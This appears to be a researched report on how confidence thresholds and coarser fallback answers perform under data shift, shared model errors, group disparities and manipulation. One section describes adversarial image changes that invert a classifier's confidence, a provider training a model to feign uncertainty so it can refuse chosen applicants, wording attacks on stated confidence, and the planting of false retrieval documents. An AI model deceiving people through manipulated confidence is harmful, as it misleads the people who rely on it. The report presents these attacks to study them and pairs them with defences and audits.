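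4. If noise brightens the corner of a new image, the network multiplies the pixel by that random value and passes the result on.

For example, with a pixel value of 0.8 and a weight of −1.5, the noise adds −1.2 to the unit's input. Ordinary training usually penalizes large weights, which pushes the unused weight towards 0, so the noise adds almost nothing. The same is true for each member of a deep ensemble trained with this penalty. Izmailov and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond blank pixels to any linear dependency among the inputs, meaning any weighted sum of input values that stays constant throughout the training data.

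Random weights along these directions also make a Bayesian model's predictions vary on unfamiliar inputs, as in Young's formula for posterior variance. This variation is useful when the model lacks relevant knowledge, but here it disrupts predictions on images that an ordinary network can still recognize. Even if the model's confidence fell as fast as its accuracy, falling back to coarser predictions would lose detail that a simpler model could have provided.

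To address this, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary. This prior improved accuracy on changed data. Their Bayesian networks were most competitive on digits that had been rotated, moved or stretched, which may explain why a variational network did so well on rotated and moved digits in the 2019 comparison.

Later evidence mostly favours ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues cite *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann and colleagues, 2023), a comparison in which ensembling made calibration more robust to shift than any single Bayesian method did. But they also cite Rahaman and Thiery (2021), who found that deep ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

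### Logistic regression against an ensemble

Averaging can also hurt when one model copes with a change much better than the others. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) trained three models to recognize normal machine bearings and three kinds of damage from vibrations. Two of the models combined many decision trees, and the third was logistic regression, a much simpler method based on weighted sums. The training recordings came from machines running at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, and the test recordings came from machines running at 1,000.

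The ensemble averaged all three models. The last column below gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) expected when the answers are ordered at random, which equals the overall error rate.

| Model and confidence score | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, most confident half | AURC | AURC, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, own confidence | 57.9% | 57.5% | 0.377 | 0.421 |
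| Ensemble, entropy | 40.6% | 55.8% | 0.392 | 0.594 |
| Ensemble, highest probability | 40.6% | 53.4% | 0.405 | 0.594 |
| Ensemble, disagreement in votes | 40.6% | 52.1% | 0.445 | 0.594 |

Logistic regression has the lowest AURC, ahead of every score computed from the ensemble, because it is more accurate. The more confident half of its answers was no more accurate than the rest, so using its confidence to decide when to fall back would have worked poorly at that threshold. The ensemble's entropy was much better at separating the ensemble's right answers from its wrong ones, although the ensemble made far more errors.

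The test data came from only four recordings, cut into overlapping pieces, and Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues present the results as descriptive. Logistic regression is also not always the safer choice. On another set of bearings, tested at a motor load that was not in the training data, it was right 69% of the time, while the two tree-based models were right 99% and 100% of the time.

Disagreement between models was more useful when the models used different evidence. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues combined a model of how the vibration changed over time with a model of its frequencies. Scoring answers by how much the two models differed gave an AURC of 0.287, compared with 0.365 when scoring by the combined model's entropy.

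### When the whole model stops working

After a shift in the data, a confidence score can still rank individual answers without showing that the model as a whole has failed. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) describes a model that ranked up to 100 AI-related US stocks by expected return. When the market changed in 2024, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings over the next 20 trading days fell from 0.072 to 0.010. For rankings over the next 90 days, it fell from 0.192 to −0.021.

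Sanderink computed an uncertainty score from a second model's estimate of how far each stock's predicted rank would be from its actual rank. The score was still somewhat informative about individual stocks. Its correlation with the actual error was 0.19 from 2024 onwards, compared with 0.14 over the whole period. But its average was slightly lower during the failure (0.259) than at other times (0.271). Summaries of the scores across all stocks predicted whether the model would work on a given day no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50).

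A confidence score that compares one input with another misses a problem that affects all of them. A fallback system that uses such a score would give coarser answers about as often as it did before the data changed, even if many more of its answers were wrong.

Sanderink got better results by tracking how well the model's recent predictions had turned out. A score based mainly on this record reached an AUROC of 0.72 overall and 0.75 from 2024 onwards. An index of expected market volatility reached only 0.45, so general turbulence was not a useful warning. The record lags because each prediction takes 20 trading days to check. Another drawback is that trading only when the score was high enough kept the model out of the market on 47% of days.

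### Whether coarser answers hold up

Coarser predictions stay reliable after the data shift if the new errors stay within the same branch of the hierarchy. In the bearing test, many errors crossed branches. The ensemble recognized only 21% of the normal recordings and labelled most of the rest as damaged. Based on the published rates, grouping its three kinds of damage together and reporting only "normal" or "damaged" would have raised its accuracy from 41% to about 58%, but a "damaged" prediction would have been correct only about 55% of the time. Such predictions would have been nearly worthless to a maintenance team deciding whether to stop a machine.

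*Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) studies cases in which the broad classes stay the same but the subclasses within them change. In one, the training examples of small vehicles are golf carts and race cars, and those of large vehicles are fire engines and double-decker buses. Teaching the network the hierarchy improved its accuracy after such a shift and made its mistakes less serious. That should help a model that falls back to coarser predictions, although its confidence may still lead it to choose the wrong level.

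The evidence from wildlife photographs is mixed. In Fergus's African test of SpeciesNet, coarser labels were wrong more often than species names, so a coarse label was not a sign of a safe answer. Coarsening did not necessarily make the answers worse, because the system used coarser labels for photographs that were harder for it to classify.

Goren and colleagues tested whether a Selective Abstraction threshold calibrated for language models on LongFact also works on a different kind of question, the FactScore biographies. Four of the five models had a worse tradeoff between risk and coverage on the biographies, and results averaged over the models were less favourable than on LongFact. The share of wrong claims still stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones.

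This is encouraging, but the shift was modest, since the questions in both sets require long factual answers. An average over five models can also look good when one of them misses its target. Strict thresholds may transfer well partly because the claims that remain are vague and so hard to get wrong.

### How a threshold misses its target

The invented example below shows two ways a shift in the data can make a confidence threshold unreliable. A developer wants 90% of answers to be right and calibrates the system on photographs from Forest A. The system names the species when its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise gives the family. Each cell shows the number of photographs, followed by the number of right answers.

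| Confidence in the species | Answer given | Forest A (calibration) | Forest B | Forest C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Species | 60 / 57 | 40 / 38 | 60 / 48 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Species | 20 / 17 | 40 / 34 | 20 / 12 |
| Below 0.7 | Family | 20 / 16 | 20 / 16 | 20 / 14 |
| Total | | 100 / 90 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 74 |

Forest B has more photographs of middling confidence, but answers at each confidence level are as accurate as before. The developer can correct for this without labelling any new photographs, by giving more weight to the calibration examples that have become more common. The weight of an input x is

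w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common such inputs were in the calibration data and q(x) is how common they are now. In the table, the weights are 40/60, 40/20 and 20/20. The weighted calibration data predict 88 right answers, which reveals the shortfall. If family names are right for 95% of the middle group, raising the threshold to 0.9 brings the total to 92.

The method assumes that an input of a given kind has the same chance of belonging to each class as before the shift, and it fails for kinds of photograph missing from the calibration set. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, add that existing versions need access to the network's internal features and need new weights for every shift.

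In Forest C, the confidence scores are distributed exactly as in Forest A, but the answers are less accurate. Counting unlabelled photographs by confidence would not reveal this drop in accuracy. The developer needs labelled photographs from Forest C to set a new threshold, which may have to be much stricter. If family names there were right for 54, 16 and 14 photographs in the three groups, giving the family every time would produce only 84 right answers. The system would have to give some broader answers, such as "mammal", to reach 90.

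### Recalibrating without new labels

Labelling new data is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the correction from unlabelled inputs. Zou, Deng and Zheng argue in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) that temperature scaling fails after a shift because the proportion of wrong answers changes. A large ImageNet classifier made about 27 errors for every 100 right answers on its calibration images. When they selected calibration images with a different ratio, the fitted temperature worked less well on the ordinary test set. A temperature fitted to easy data also works poorly on harder data.

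Their method fits one correction to the ordinary calibration images and another to a selection with ten wrong answers for every right one. It then mixes the two, giving the ordinary correction a weight of

α = average confidence on the new data / average confidence on the calibration data.

If average confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, α is 0.75. If the ordinary correction multiplies the raw scores by 0.8 and the other correction multiplies them by 0.4, the mixture multiplies them by 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The classifier becomes less confident and falls back to coarser predictions more often.

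Salvador and colleagues create several substitute calibration sets by distorting labelled images at different strengths. They choose the set on which the model's average confidence is closest to its average on the new images, then apply the temperature fitted to that set. In one example, the new images had an elastic distortion and the substitutes were pixelated, but the set with the closest average confidence still gave the lowest calibration error.

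Both methods treat lower average confidence as a sign that accuracy has fallen. This is reasonable for many distorted images, where the two tend to fall together. But average confidence need not change at all in Forest C, and average uncertainty did not rise in the stock-ranking failure. Neither method would correct much in such a case, so the developer would still need to check some answers from the new setting.

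## Errors made with high confidence

Suppose five separately trained language models have all learned the same false association. Barack Obama lived in Chicago for years, and texts mention the two together so often that each model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.99 as his birthplace. The correct answer is Honolulu. The average probability is 0.99, the models' mutual information is zero, and twenty samples from any one model would nearly all agree. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore answers "Chicago". "United States" would have been right, but the system falls back to a coarser answer only when its confidence in the specific one is below the threshold.

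The agreement shows that training reliably produces the answer. It is evidence that the answer is correct only to the extent that models that are wrong tend to give different answers. A stricter threshold of 0.995 would withhold "Chicago", but also every correct answer with a confidence of 0.99. Fine-tuning on agreed answers, as in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, would teach the model to keep answering "Chicago".

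Some confident errors are unavoidable, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 1% of the answers it gives with 0.99 confidence. Questions on which a model is confidently wrong nearly every time are a harder problem. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found 746 medical exam questions on which eight samples from one model all agreed, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

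Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question is not necessarily a better guide to correctness in more consistent models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples per question on difficult science and mathematics problems. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model.

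### Recall and truth inside a model

A model's internal activations might reveal errors that aren't apparent from its answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12,293 factual prompts on two open models in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, the source of the Obama example. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later words. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated", because the model was relying on something it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors "unassociated".

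The table shows how well three signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Classifier trained on the last token's internal state | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Token probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors. The trained classifier did better, but it detected them far less reliably than the other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and a model can recall a false association in much the same way as a fact.

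LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. If a filter removed every unassociated error, 29% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about well-known subjects and 1% of those about the least-known subjects. The tests of DRAG showed that falling back to coarser answers helps most with obscure people and places, so it offers the least protection on the subjects people probably ask about most.

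Training LLaMA to refuse did not solve the problem of associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts that led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It refused about as many (29.5%) of the prompts it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for prompts that led to them only to 33%.

These results cover short factual prompts and two models with seven or eight billion parameters. The sorting rule also selects associated errors by the influence of the subject's name, which is one way they resemble correct answers. Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the network, so the rule alone is less likely to have produced the result. They did not test whether asking the model to state its confidence would work better.

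### Confident errors about things a model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong even when it is able to give the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They put each question in a different setting, such as a request from a child working on a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly.

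Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held whether confidence was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy. Post-training made the problem worse. About 20% of the errors had a probability above 0.5 in one pretrained model, and about 20% had a probability above 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. A model with 27 billion parameters was as confident in its errors as one with nine billion, or slightly more so.

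Any imperfect score leaves some errors above its best threshold, so these shares alone do not prove that the confident errors are a distinct group. Simhi and colleagues provide better evidence by showing that some of the same confident errors recurred when they replaced the child's request with a conversation between two students. For Llama on one set of questions, the overlap between the confident errors in the two settings was 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

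A system could catch some of these errors and fall back to a coarser answer if it asked the question in several ways. Samples from the child's request might all agree on the wrong answer, while a plainly worded version would produce the right one and reveal the conflict. Rewording would not help with the five models that have all learned "Chicago".

### The same wrong answer from different models

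The models in an ensemble may come from different companies, which ought to make their errors more varied. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% and the other 5%, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The most it can be is 5%, when the weaker model makes every error that the better one makes.

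Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

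Models may choose the same wrong answer partly because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked as wrong. In six of them, the official answer was incorrect or more than one option was right. Such cases were rare, but near-unanimous disagreement with an answer key is a good reason to check the key.

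Shared errors limit the accuracy of majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

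Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel provides:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. With an average correlation of 0.391, they provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. However many similar models joined the panel, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of these unanimous verdicts matched the majority view of 100 people. Independent errors would have made that figure 99.99%. Some of the items were ambiguous, so a mismatch with the majority view is not always a clear mistake.

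A fallback triggered by disagreement can catch an error only if the models give different answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. No vote could have produced the right answer to these problems, but if the models gave different wrong answers, their disagreement would still have lowered confidence and triggered a fallback. Agreement may therefore have hidden errors on fewer than 5.2% of the problems. In a more favourable test, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel was unanimous and wrong on six of 198 science problems. Two of the six were excluded, and the other four errors came from shared conventions or assumptions, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole.

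A second model can add information that the first one lacks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable a model's answer is under a second model. This score detected errors better than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs on a broad test of academic knowledge.

Pairing models from different families does little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the activations of 15 open models. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind of classifier, the share was higher in mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A more accurate second model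 may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

### Gains on average, losses for some groups

Confident errors can also cluster in one group of inputs. In the invented example below, a classifier has learned to recognize waterbirds partly by the water behind them. Each cell shows the number of photographs, then the number classified correctly.

| Confidence | Usual background | Unusual background | All photographs |
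|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 700 / 686 | 50 / 15 | 750 / 701 |
| Below 0.9 | 200 / 154 | 50 / 30 | 250 / 184 |
| Total | 900 / 840 | 100 / 45 | 1,000 / 885 |

Withholding answers with confidence below 0.9 raises the classifier's overall accuracy from 88.5% to 93.5%. Accuracy rises from 93% to 98% for birds on their usual background but falls from 45% to 30% for birds on an unusual one. The background misleads the classifier most on the photographs where the classifier is most confident. A separate, stricter threshold for the second group would not help if the most confident answers in that group are also the least accurate.

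In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that when image and text classifiers abstained more often, average accuracy improved, but gaps between groups could widen and accuracy fell for some groups. They also showed that, for confidence distributions of a common shape, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the classifier starts above 50% on that group and lowers it if the classifier starts below. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) found that a similar problem can arise when models predict numbers.

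As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This kind of training generally requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, so it does not protect groups that nobody has identified. Fallback has the same weakness as abstention, because it would give coarser answers for the 50 uncertain photographs with unusual backgrounds but leave the 35 confident errors in place.

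### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can mislead a fallback system without changing the classifier's predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that tiny changes to images can make a classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones without changing its accuracy. The changes also affected deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and they could work without knowledge of the target network. A fallback system would then make right answers coarser and leave wrong ones specific, and testing the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

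A common defence against altered images is to train the model on them. This protects mainly against the kinds of alteration the developer anticipated, and it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Developers can also monitor how often confident answers are right, but this requires labels for recent inputs.

A model's provider may have its own reason to distort the model's confidence. Rabanser shows that a provider can train a model to be artificially unsure about chosen people while keeping its predictions accurate. A lender could use this to turn applicants away on the grounds that the model was uncertain. With fallback, the provider could give some customers precise answers and others only vague ones.

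In the proposed defence, an auditor compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset, and a cryptographic proof shows, without revealing the model's weights, that the reported scores come from the deployed model. Suppose the model is correct for 95% of the targeted applicants but gives them a confidence of 0.6. If they make up 2% of the reference data, this gap of 0.35 adds only 0.007 to the expected calibration error, so the auditor has to examine each confidence level separately. The audit fails if the reference data contain nobody from the targeted group. A gap alone also does not prove intent, since some honestly trained classifiers are underconfident.

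The confidence that language models state in words can also be manipulated. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that small changes in wording that preserved a question's meaning could distort the stated confidence and often changed the answer. Common defences were largely ineffective or made the problem worse. Developers can also use token probabilities or repeated samples, but Simhi and colleagues' results show that a change of setting can produce errors that those signals miss too.

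### Checks from outside the model

If all the members of an ensemble share an error, correcting it requires information that they lack. Wang and colleagues tested whether retrieved documents could provide it. When eight samples agreed, their system searched a medical library for evidence against the answer and asked the model again. Across three sets of questions, the main model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong majority answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. When the documents were irrelevant, it changed only 1% of the wrong answers, so the content of the evidence mattered.

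Most wrong answers did not change when challenged. At these rates, withholding every answer that changed would remove 14 to 27 of the 100 unanimous errors in the first example, but also 21 to 36 of the 646 right answers. Wang and colleagues got better results by combining the share of samples that kept their answer with a measure of whether the samples' explanations supported one another. With a threshold set by Learn-Then-Test, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models with eight billion parameters, and the challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question.

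How well retrieval works depends on the quality of the documents and on how the model uses them. Manrique and colleagues cite a study in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly. Documents can also mislead a model that was right. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama documents that contradicted its answers, up to 28% of its correct majority answers changed. Anyone able to add false documents to the library could exploit this.

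More varied training data would address the cause of some shared errors. If one of the five models in the opening example had learned the right birthplace and gave "Honolulu" 0.99, the average for "Chicago" would fall to about 0.79. The system would move up to "United States", which is correct. But if 19 of 20 models had learned "Chicago", the average would be 0.94 and the error would pass the threshold again. Variety helps only if enough sources are free of the error, and models from different companies may have been trained on many of the same web pages.

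Developers can also audit a system on errors they know about, such as common misconceptions. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of pairs of models to find false claims that both had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, so success on known errors is weak evidence that a detector will catch unknown ones.

Their other check needs no labels. It gives two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as 61 < 72 and 61 > 72, written out in words. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were false. It cannot detect an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. The five models would do this if asked whether Obama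 was born in Chicago or somewhere else.

Human reviewers can't correct a confident error like "Chicago" if the system sends them only its uncertain cases. The developer should also have people check a random sample of the answers that pass the threshold. If they find no errors in 300 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among such answers is below about 1%. Sampling shows how common confident errors are but doesn't catch most of them, and a rare group of inputs may need its own sample.

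Other models are a poor substitute for human reviewers. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions and agreed with one another more than with human experts' consensus labels. Human reviewers are fallible too, especially after seeing a confident answer. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had training in AI and consulting the model was optional. Reviewers would probably catch more errors if they recorded their own answer before seeing the model's.
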